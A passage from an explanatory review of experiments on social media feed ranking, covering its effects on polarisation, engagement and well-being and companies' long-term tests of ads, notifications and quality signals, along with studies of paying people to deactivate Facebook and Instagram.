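*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build a browser extension that intercepts posts and reorders them before the user sees them. The platform doesn't have to cooperate, so the researchers control the data. But the extension can't change what people see in a phone app, where most social media use takes place.

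Most of the results below are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or feeds differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

### Engagement, date order and stated preference

A *chronological feed* shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of feed with Twitter's engagement ranking for 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers collected the data themselves, using a browser extension and Twitter's public data service. For each user, they took the top ten tweets from the engagement feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

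In the table, the emotion scales run from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The preference scale shows whether users said they wanted to see tweets like the one shown, from −1 (no) through 0 (indifferent) to 1 (yes).

| Average per tweet | Chronological | Engagement | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
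| Happiness felt by the reader | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
| Share attacking the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader wants more like it, all tweets | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Reader wants more like it, political tweets | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and all the differences in the table remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The least certain is the small overall preference for the engagement feed (p = 0.02).

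The engagement feed was angrier and more hostile than the chronological feed, and its tweets made people feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Users slightly preferred its tweets overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so more time spent did not mean that people were seeing more of the political tweets they wanted.

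Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets by picking the ten that each user most wanted to see. Its tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed, but choosing tweets this way can also favour insults to the other party. If a Democrat wants to see a tweet that insults Republicans, doesn't want to see one that insults Democrats, and is indifferent to a polite tweet by a Republican, a feed with room for only one of them will show the insult to Republicans.

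The users' feeds changed in much this way, with fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The new feed did not significantly improve how people felt about their opponents compared with the engagement feed.

A small change to the method largely avoided this. Many tweets had tied because users could only answer yes, indifferent or no. The researchers had first broken these ties at random. When they instead broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

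The third feed was an exploratory simulation, and nobody used it. It drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of them chosen by the engagement ranking. A platform could search a far larger pool and might find polite posts from the other side that users would welcome. But it would have to predict what users want to see, because they rarely tell it.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked beyond politics to basic human values. They labelled the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users and compared them with the values those users said they held. They attribute the mismatch they found to conflicts between values in the content people engage with.

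### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes when measured between two weeks and three months later.

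The result was later disputed because of Facebook's emergency measures around the election. If those measures made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, the study did not compare the chronological feed with Facebook's normal ranking. As Gauthier and colleagues point out, companies can change their algorithms during an experiment without telling the researchers. This can affect independent studies too.

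They ran their own experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

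The effects below are in SD, with 95% confidence intervals or p-values in brackets.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 (p = 0.45) |
| Partisanship and polarisation | 0.00 (p = 0.82) | 0.00 (p = 0.88) |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 (p = 0.34) | +0.01 (p = 0.63) |

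Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched to it thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 5.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 10.2). People who switched were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0). The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

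Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people. With the algorithm on, people began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think opinions did not move back because people who return to the chronological feed still see those activists' posts.

To check this, the researchers looked at what people's chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. For people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed (2.6 to 15.5). This may also explain the result on Facebook and Instagram, where the experiment only switched the algorithm off.

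However, people who choose a chronological feed may react to an algorithm differently from people who don't. Those who had chosen one were older and better educated, for example. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed.

| Content | Chronological | Algorithmic |
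|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative share of political posts | 31.3% | 34.2% |

The algorithm evidently favoured popular posts, but the study can't show why it favoured conservative ones. They may have drawn more engagement, or X may have promoted them for other reasons.

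The simulations in the previous section assumed that a recommender can change people. This experiment is good evidence that a real one changed people's political opinions, because it measured opinions in a survey rather than through clicks. It does not show that the new opinions made people click more, or that X's training rewarded the algorithm for changing opinions. A change of opinion also does not in itself make a person better or worse off.

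### Changing how often people see hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move only posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or anti-democratic attitudes. They measured *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Someone who rates their own party at 80 degrees out of 100 and the other at 20 has a gap of 60. After ten days with these posts further down the feed, participants' gap had narrowed by 2.1 degrees, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

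Hiding such posts may cost a platform money. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from users and measured how much they used the platforms and how many ads they saw. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that toxic content gets more engagement. In the earlier invented example, a user sees ten ads per visit and brings in $6.00 a month. If hiding toxic posts shortened each visit enough to lose one ad, the platform would earn $5.40 a month from that user.

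#### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. They chose three through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. Their sample was 9,386 American adults who kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

The extension sent the text of the first posts in each feed to the researchers' server, which returned a new order after half a second. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same delay but came back unchanged, so participants couldn't tell from the delay whether their feed was different. Participants in the X study, by contrast, knew which feed they were on. The research team controlled the data, though Google's Jigsaw unit supplied the software behind two of the rankings and helped fund those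 tests.

One of the rankings sorted posts roughly by

bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

where each term is an average of scores from language classifiers. The bridging score is high for posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Unlike the feed formulas described earlier, this one contains no prediction of what the user will do. If a post scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.2 for persuasion and 0.1 for toxicity, its total is 0.45. With a toxicity score of 0.9, it would drop to 0.05.

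A simpler version used the bridging scores alone. The other three rankings added or replaced posts:

- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value. It rated each post from 1 to 5 for each party and used the lower rating, so a post that Republicans would rate 5 and Democrats 1 scored only 1.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* inserted posts in which liberals take positions usually associated with conservatives, or the reverse.
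- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 news outlets with a range of political leanings.

Averaged over all five rankings, the index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (p < 0.05), and the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. In the United States the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of widening. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

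The evidence on polarisation is not strong. With ten main outcomes, the study had about a 40% chance of at least one passing the 5% test by luck, even if none had really changed (assuming they were independent). But polarisation was lower under all five rankings, and Piccardi's experiment had found a similar effect. The largest reductions came from *Add News* (0.044 SD) and the formula above (0.042 SD).

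Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An index of the answers fell by 0.038 SD (p < 0.01). The drop was largest for *Add News* (0.068 SD) and *Challenging Stereotypes* (0.064 SD). Both rankings inserted posts from accounts that users did not follow, and news is often upsetting. The formula above did not significantly reduce the index, which makes it the more promising of the two rankings that lowered polarisation.

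Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier rankings need not conflict with a business model built on engagement. The results on X support this, but Facebook and Reddit might lose some ad revenue. The increase on X suggests that X's ranking was not maximising time spent, at least for people using a desktop browser.

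The effects could be larger on a phone. People do most of their scrolling there, and the extension left those feeds unchanged.

### A better recommender at Netflix

Personalisation can also help people find things they like. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers from February to April 2025. For 60 days, one group kept the old recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. Netflix controlled the experiment and the data, and employed all the researchers.

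| Outcome | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Titles given a thumbs-up | +0.57% |

For somebody who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 seconds a day. Netflix had 97 billion viewing hours in the first half of 2026, and 0.37% of that would be about 360 million hours.

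The improved recommender showed people fewer of the biggest hits and more moderately popular titles. According to Aridor and colleagues, a hit produces so much data that even an older system can tell who will like it, whereas an obscure film produces too little for any system to learn from. The improvements therefore helped most with moderately popular titles. For example, an older system might recommend this week's hit to a viewer who has no interest in it but would enjoy a Danish crime series, and the viewer would watch nothing.

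The extra viewing in this example benefits the viewer, but the experiment measured viewing, not welfare. Viewing would also have increased if the recommendations had been more moreish, in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense.

The ratings help a little to tell the two apart. People gave more thumbs-up in total, so they probably found more titles they liked, but the share of titles that received a thumbs-up fell slightly. The improved recommender may have chosen slightly worse titles, or people may have gone on to titles they liked less after watching their favourites. The researchers tried to separate these explanations but could not tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse. Ratings given soon after watching also can't show whether people later regretted staying up to watch.

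### Why the results differ

Engagement was the easiest outcome to change. It fell when Facebook and Instagram users lost algorithmic ranking, and rose when X users gained it and when Netflix improved its recommendations. Engagement did not always fall when researchers replaced a platform's ranking with their own. On X, users spent more time under such a ranking.

Attitudes changed less consistently, partly because the studies measured different attitudes. On X, participants changed their views on current events but not their feelings about the two parties. Opinions about a new criminal investigation are probably easier to change than long-held party loyalties.

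The treatments also differed. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone. Switching from X's algorithm to date order reduces the share of posts from activists, more than doubles the share from news outlets, and removes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If some of these changes make people warmer towards the other party and others make them colder, the average effect could be near zero.

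A chronological feed is a poor substitute for a feed designed to benefit users, because date order has its own biases. Somebody who posts 30 times a day takes up 30 places in their followers' feeds, however dull the posts are. The accounts a user follows may also reflect years of algorithmic suggestions. In the Twitter study, people preferred the chronological feed for politics but not overall, and the feed built from their stated preferences contained less anger than the engagement feed. A study that finds date order no better than engagement ranking doesn't show that engagement ranking is good for users, since both may be worse than a third option.

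A feed can reduce polarisation without being better for the person reading it. *Add News* made people less hostile towards the other party but gave them worse experiences. Society might still gain from this trade-off, but a survey of users would not show it.

There is little evidence on well-being. On X, the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on was a 0.03 SD increase in dissatisfaction with life. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.10, which rules out a large effect in either direction but not a small one. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being, in a study that lasted longer but changed only desktop feeds. Neither experiment measured what people would pay to have one feed rather than the other.

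These experiments also can't show how creators would respond, because a creator has little reason to change their posts when a ranking applies to only a few thousand people. Stray and colleagues expect that if a whole platform adopted one of their rankings, creators would write more constructively, which would increase the benefits. But creators also learn to game rankings, as in Immorlica and colleagues' model. Some might sincerely try to reach the other side, and others might just add a few compassionate phrases to the same attacks.

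## Companies' own experiments with longer-term measures

A platform that sells clicks also has a reason not to annoy its users, who may click less in future or leave. If this reason were strong enough, profit alone would stop platforms from chasing clicks at their users' expense. Companies can test whether it is strong enough with far larger and longer experiments than those of outside researchers.

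However, platforms typically test a feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). A change that loses money for three months and then becomes profitable would fail such a test.

### How people learn to ignore ads

Someone who clicks on a few useless ads may stop looking at ads. Google's engineers call this *ads blindness* and a growing willingness to click *sightedness*. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, measured both on Google's search pages.

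The main difficulty is separating the effect of what people learn from the immediate effect of a change. If Google removes its weakest ads, the average click rate rises at once because the remaining ads are better. Any effect of learning adds to this over weeks or months, and is often so small that seasonal swings in the immediate effect can hide it.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes two solutions. In the first, one group sees the new selection of ads for about three months while a control group sees the old one. Then both groups see the same ads. If one group still clicks more than the other, the difference must come from the ads they saw before.

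That result is available only at the end, so the second solution adds a group that Google picks afresh each day from a large pool of users who normally see the old ads. Each day, this group and the long-term group both see the new ads, but only the long-term group is used to them. The difference between their click rates therefore measures learning as it happens.

In this invented example, a search engine shows 1,000 ads, which bring 30 clicks at $1 each. It drops the weakest 250, which brought 2.5 clicks in total. Ninety days later, the long-term group clicks on 3.95% of the remaining ads and the fresh group on 3.67%, so learning has raised the click rate by 7.8%.

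Google followed ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads in this way. Each time, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here L is the final change and τ describes how slowly people learn. Fitting the curve gives an estimate of L before people have finished learning. If L is 10% and τ is 60 days, the learned change after 90 days is 7.8%, as in the example.

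To turn this into long-run revenue, one needs a formula for what the platform earns. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, use one that they call analogous to Google's:

revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

A short test measures the initial effect of a change on these four numbers. The long-run estimate replaces the initial click rate with the rate people will settle at. The table does this for the example, holding the number of sessions and the price fixed.

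| Time since the cut | Click rate | Clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.00% | 30.0 | $30.00 |
| First day | 3.67% | 27.5 | $27.50 |
| 14 days | 3.74% | 28.1 | $28.07 |
| 90 days | 3.95% | 29.6 | $29.64 |
| Final level | 4.03% | 30.3 | $30.25 |

A two-week test would show revenue down 6%, and after three months it would still be down 1%. Revenue would pass its old level after about five months, but the company would need about 22 months to recover everything it had lost. A manager judged on this quarter's revenue would have no reason to make the change.

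Google had few long-term results because each study took months, so it built a model that predicts learning from measurements available in a short test. Hohnhold and colleagues found that learning depended mainly on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including both the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to.

This finding also helps answer the objection that browsers that keep their cookies for months may be unusual. Google used cookies, which are small stored files, to recognise the browsers it followed. But Hohnhold and colleagues see no reason why such a bias would depend on ad quality. Their model covers changes to which ads appear, and they found changes to page design much harder to predict.

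### What Google did with the results

Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but they give no revenue figures. Google had already changed its ad ranking in 2011 to allow for each ad's long-term effects, with more emphasis on whether people were satisfied after clicking.

Poor ads lower future click rates, so a patient platform bears part of the cost of showing them. In undated internal slides, which became an exhibit in the search antitrust case, Google (2023) gave the value of showing an ad as

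long-term value = bid × predicted CTR − β

where β is the cost of blindness. It resembles the charge for hidden costs that Abrams and Schwarz proposed in 2007.

The slides describe a set of changes called Melting Pot, which raised β and greatly reduced the number of ads shown. Google's revenue fell substantially at first but recovered after several months. The slides also list a gain of about 0.4% in "query learning", which presumably means that people searched more.

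But β also sets a minimum price. Suppose an ad with a 3% click rate has no rival. If β is 1 cent per impression, the advertiser must pay at least $0.33 a click, and if β is 2 cents, at least $0.67. Google described pricing and protecting users as inseparable purposes, and said that it set these minimums to maximise long-term revenue. When revenue recovers after an increase in β, part of the recovery may therefore come from higher prices rather than from more contented users.

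Google's researchers have since extended the idea by modelling an auction in which the ads a user sees in one round change that user's click rate in the next, PPC Land reports.

#### More ads still paid at LinkedIn

LinkedIn borrowed Google's design and got a less encouraging result. Its feed normally put at least six posts between ads, and Yan and colleagues tested gaps from three to nine. Each long-term group had about a million members. For comparison, about 50 million others saw the altered feed in roughly one session in 240, too rarely to get used to it.

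People shown more ads clicked on a smaller share of them and interacted less with the feed, and the effect on ad clicks grew over time. But the learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one, and LinkedIn still earned more by showing more ads. Most of the long-term effects were still growing after three months, so the final effects may be larger. Ad quality was the same in every group, whereas Google had found quality to be the main cause of learning.

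The method has also spread to Microsoft. The company's paper *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) proposes a simpler way to estimate learning that needs no extra groups, though seasonal changes can distort it more easily.

### YouTube's changes of objective

In 2012 YouTube chose to accept fewer clicks in order to increase viewing time. It told video makers that its search results and suggestions had been designed to drive views, which rewarded clickbait. From March 2012 its suggestions favoured videos that kept people watching, counting time spent on later videos as well as the next one. After a test that it summed up as "less clicking, more watching", YouTube then changed its search ranking in the same way.

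Views plunged, and according to Business Insider, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow swung between pride and panic until the figures showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising. An earlier Softpedia report, *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, said that total time on the site also fell at first, and put average viewing per video at 3.95 minutes, up from 2.96 a year earlier. Business Insider gave the increase as one minute to four, probably from misreading a rise *of* one minute as a rise *from* one minute.

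Cunningham and colleagues cite a later account by Goodrow in which clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term. *Retention* here means that people keep choosing to use the platform. It can be measured, for instance, by how many people are active each day or month.

Watch time was a better measure than clicks, but YouTube was still inferring people's feelings from their behaviour. If viewers watched more, YouTube wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". But viewers would also watch more of a video that was merely hard to stop watching. The simulations of preference shifts also showed that an objective that counts later viewing can reward a recommender for changing what people want.

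YouTube later began surveying a sample of viewers about particular videos, and it trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. In one version, the possible answers ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". The scale was weighted towards positive answers because people give almost everything a 4 or a 5 on an ordinary five-point scale.

It also lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group that still had the old ranking.

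### Fewer notifications

Notifications pose the same problem as ads, since each one may bring a visit today but teach the user to ignore the next. In *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Meta's data scientists describe a test in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications. Traffic fell at first, according to Smart Interface Design Patterns, a site for designers. Meta kept the test running for a year because its analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end of the year it was higher among the users who received fewer notifications.

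Part of the trouble at Instagram was that the model chose notifications by predicted click-through rate. Meta (2022) compared it with a model that estimated how much difference each notification would make. Suppose one user would open Instagram on 95 days out of 100 without notifications, and daily notifications get 60 clicks but bring only one extra visit. Another user would open it on 20 days, and notifications get 12 clicks and bring 10 extra visits. The click model favours the first user because it counts clicks from people who would have visited anyway, much as eBay paid for clicks by its regular customers.

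With the second kind of model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications than with the click model, and engagement did not decline. Instagram only had to choose a better quantity for the model to predict, and did not have to wait for a benefit.

### Which signals keep people coming back

Cunningham and colleagues gathered 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms, for a day and checked the group's points of agreement against public evidence. The researchers were looking for *non-engagement signals*, such as surveys and quality scores, that might improve a ranking based on predicted reactions. The table summarises their findings about retention.

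| Signal in the ranking | Effect on retention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement, compared with date order | higher | several large experiments |
| Longer or more deliberate reactions, compared with quick ones | higher | YouTube's 2012 change and participants' reports |
| Quality scores | often higher, sometimes after an early gain from leaving them out | tests at Facebook and YouTube, and participants' reports |
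| Surveys about single posts or videos | higher for some questions | participants' reports only |

The evidence for the first row is strong. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, people with roughly chronological feeds spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

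But the feeds that won these comparisons used more than engagement predictions to rank posts. When Facebook users switched to date order in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70%, because the usual ranking had been limiting it. Some of the extra use may therefore be due to quality scores.

Facebook tested those scores separately by removing some of them for a random group of users. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for websites stuffed with ads had the largest effects. After a month without them, people saw about 0.4% more posts, so a two-week test would have favoured abolishing the penalties. After two years, however, those people were less active than everyone else.

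Using quality scores can reduce engagement because people often react most to the worst material. Participants found the conflict between quality and engagement strongest for sharing, and for posts about politics or health. A partial solution is to reward posts that appeal to a varied audience. An internal Facebook study found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful than those with a like-minded one.

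#### Asking users

Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items in their rankings. The answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Even so, in a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would say a political post was "worth your time", which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

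Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that such surveys can increase retention. Milli and colleagues, working outside the platforms, tested a feed built from stated preferences, but nobody used the feed, so the test can't show whether such surveys increase retention.

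A survey is also not entirely neutral, because the company chooses the question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers can be used to justify a controversial decision.

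Settings and buttons let users state their preferences without a survey, but on most platforms only a few per cent use them, and the rest aren't necessarily content. When Meta offered people the choice to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Responses from the few can still be used to improve everyone's feed. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the X that dismisses a post to predict what people would dislike. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

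Companies have more recently disclosed that they use such signals. X's weights of August 2026 include the large penalty for posts that a user is likely to mark "not interested", but a list of weights can't show whether people stay longer as a result. Netflix's 2025 experiment found a small rise in the number of days on which people watched anything, which is close to a measure of retention, but it tested several improvements together and so can't show which of them mattered.

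### Regretted habits

All the successes above were in keeping people clicking, watching or returning. Retention still measures behaviour, so someone who opens an app every morning after resolving to delete it counts the same as someone who is glad to use it.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users return just as reliably to a feed worth 1 point per visit as to one worth 10, so a company that measured only retention would not notice the difference.

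Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines its goal by what people want when they think ahead, rather than by how long they stay. It suggests asking people for their preferences, or using signals that take them some deliberation or effort to give. A company could use these measures alongside retention, but it has no profit motive to prefer them when they conflict with retention.

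Companies have found it hard to change direct measures of well-being. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to test a ranking change meant to encourage "meaningful social interactions". It found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. If the two groups were of equal size, the survey should usually have detected a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. An Instagram study found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect well-being.

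Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a ranking change typically shifts such broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect, partly because experiments on individual users don't capture how publishers adapt to a new ranking. A small average can also hide a large effect on a few people, such as someone with an eating disorder whose feed fills with diet videos.

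### Results that companies choose to publish

The best-known of these studies report successes, with titles like "It's Good for Users and Business" and "why less is more". A company that sent fewer notifications for a year and permanently lost traffic would have little reason to publish the result, so we can't use the published successes to estimate how often giving up short-term gains helps in the long run. LinkedIn's finding that more ads raised revenue is a useful exception to this pattern.

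Some of the most informative results come from Google slides made public through a lawsuit, and from leaked documents and a journalist's book that describe Facebook's test without quality scores. These sources are less likely to be promotional than the companies' own publications, but somebody still selected the material, and the slides are heavily redacted.

Outsiders have not repeated the main experiments, and could hardly do so without a company's help, because they would need to control the ads or notifications of a very large number of people for months. LinkedIn and Microsoft have used similar methods, which supports Google's way of measuring learning but does not confirm that halving Google's mobile ads paid for itself.

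## Experiments that pay people to use social media less

A platform's logs show how often people come back, but not whether they would be better off staying away. To find out, researchers pay randomly chosen users to give up a platform for a few weeks, then compare their well-being with that of people who kept using it.

### Four weeks without Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known of these experiments, run before the 2018 US midterm election. The researchers assigned 580 people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and compared them with 1,081 others.

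Those who left spent less time online, even on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They reported higher well-being and were less politically polarised. But they also knew less about the news, which researchers would not have found by asking only about mood.

After the payments ended, people still used Facebook much less than before and put a lower value on it.

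### The 2020 election experiment

A far larger study took place before the 2020 presidential election. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta, which placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. Only people willing to leave the platform for $25 a week could take part. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for just the first week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a deactivation study, and the comparison covers the remaining five weeks, when only the first group was paid to stay away.

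Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the answers into one index of emotional state.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Time on the platform's app, minutes a day | −37 | −20 |
| Time on all phone apps, minutes a day | −9 | no significant change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
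| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| The same, adjusted for all 61 outcomes tested | 0.002 | 0.14 |

Some people accepted the offer but logged in anyway. On a typical day, 15–20% of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The estimates in the table are adjusted for this, so they show the effect of staying away completely.

Both improvements are small. Leaving Facebook would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The average psychological treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness training, improves well-being by 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times as much as leaving Facebook. The Instagram result is also not statistically significant by the researchers' test after the adjustment.

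Some groups may have gained more than others. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group of Instagram users. Leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35 most. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences need confirming.

People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but about 28 of those minutes went to other apps such as YouTube, TikTok and Twitter. People who left Instagram did not spend less time on their phones. The study therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with whatever people used instead. The 2018 experiment had found a bigger shift to offline activities, but it relied on people's own reports, while this study tracked some participants' phone use.

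Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, which excluded from the start anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to deactivate their account. The deactivation group was offered $125 more than the control group, and the extra money may have slightly improved their mood. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

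### Why reviews of the evidence disagree

Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations (SD), with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. The highest came from a trial with only 140 people. On average, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.28 SD wide, so a typical trial could not have distinguished an effect of 0.06 SD from zero.

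Reviews that pool such trials reach different conclusions. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) covers experiments in which people gave up social media entirely. According to PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, the review found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and breaks of nearly a month worked no better than short ones.

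Ferguson's earlier review of 27 experiments, published in 2024, had also found no effect distinguishable from zero. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues objected that Ferguson had not checked whether the length of the restriction mattered. They reanalysed his data and concluded that the interventions did improve mental health.

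A null result from small trials doesn't contradict the 2020 experiment. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 articles, whose trials had 5,544 participants in total, with an average age of 23. A simple comparison between two halves of a group that size would miss an effect of 0.06 SD about 40% of the time. The 2020 experiment had over 31,000 people in its final survey, so it deserves more weight on the average effect among adults, though it covers only one unusual autumn. These results provide little evidence about children.

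*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) later applied the same method to AI. The researchers paid people $40 a week for two weeks to stop using it. They recruited 625 people in order to detect an effect size of at least 0.3, which is five times the estimate for Facebook. The study could easily miss an effect as small as Facebook's.

### How bonuses and limits reveal self-control problems

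*'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) notes that people who want to use Facebook less usually have more specific goals than leaving it, such as scrolling less through the news feed while still posting in a university group, or staying off Facebook during exams.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) studied such partial reductions with two treatments, one of which was a temporary bonus for using social media less. People cut down while the bonus was available and continued to use social media less after it ended. This suggests that social media use is habit-forming, meaning that using it today makes people want to use it more later.

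The other treatment let people set limits on their own future screen time. Someone who expects to use their phone as much as they should has no reason to set one. The limits substantially reduced use, which suggests that people expected to give in to temptation and wanted to prevent it.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated that 31% of social media use is due to poor self-control. Neither treatment measures this share directly, so they fitted an economic model to the experiment's results. The simplified example below uses invented numbers to show how such a calculation can work for someone who spends 150 minutes a day on social media.

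1. A month-long bonus cuts use by 45 minutes a day. The next month, without the bonus, use is still 15 minutes below its old level, so a third of any reduction carries over to the following month.
2. When offered limits instead, the person sets ones that cut use by 15 minutes in the first month. This is the effect of the temptation they foresee.
3. The person foresees only half of the temptation, so removing all of it would cut use by 30 minutes in the first month.
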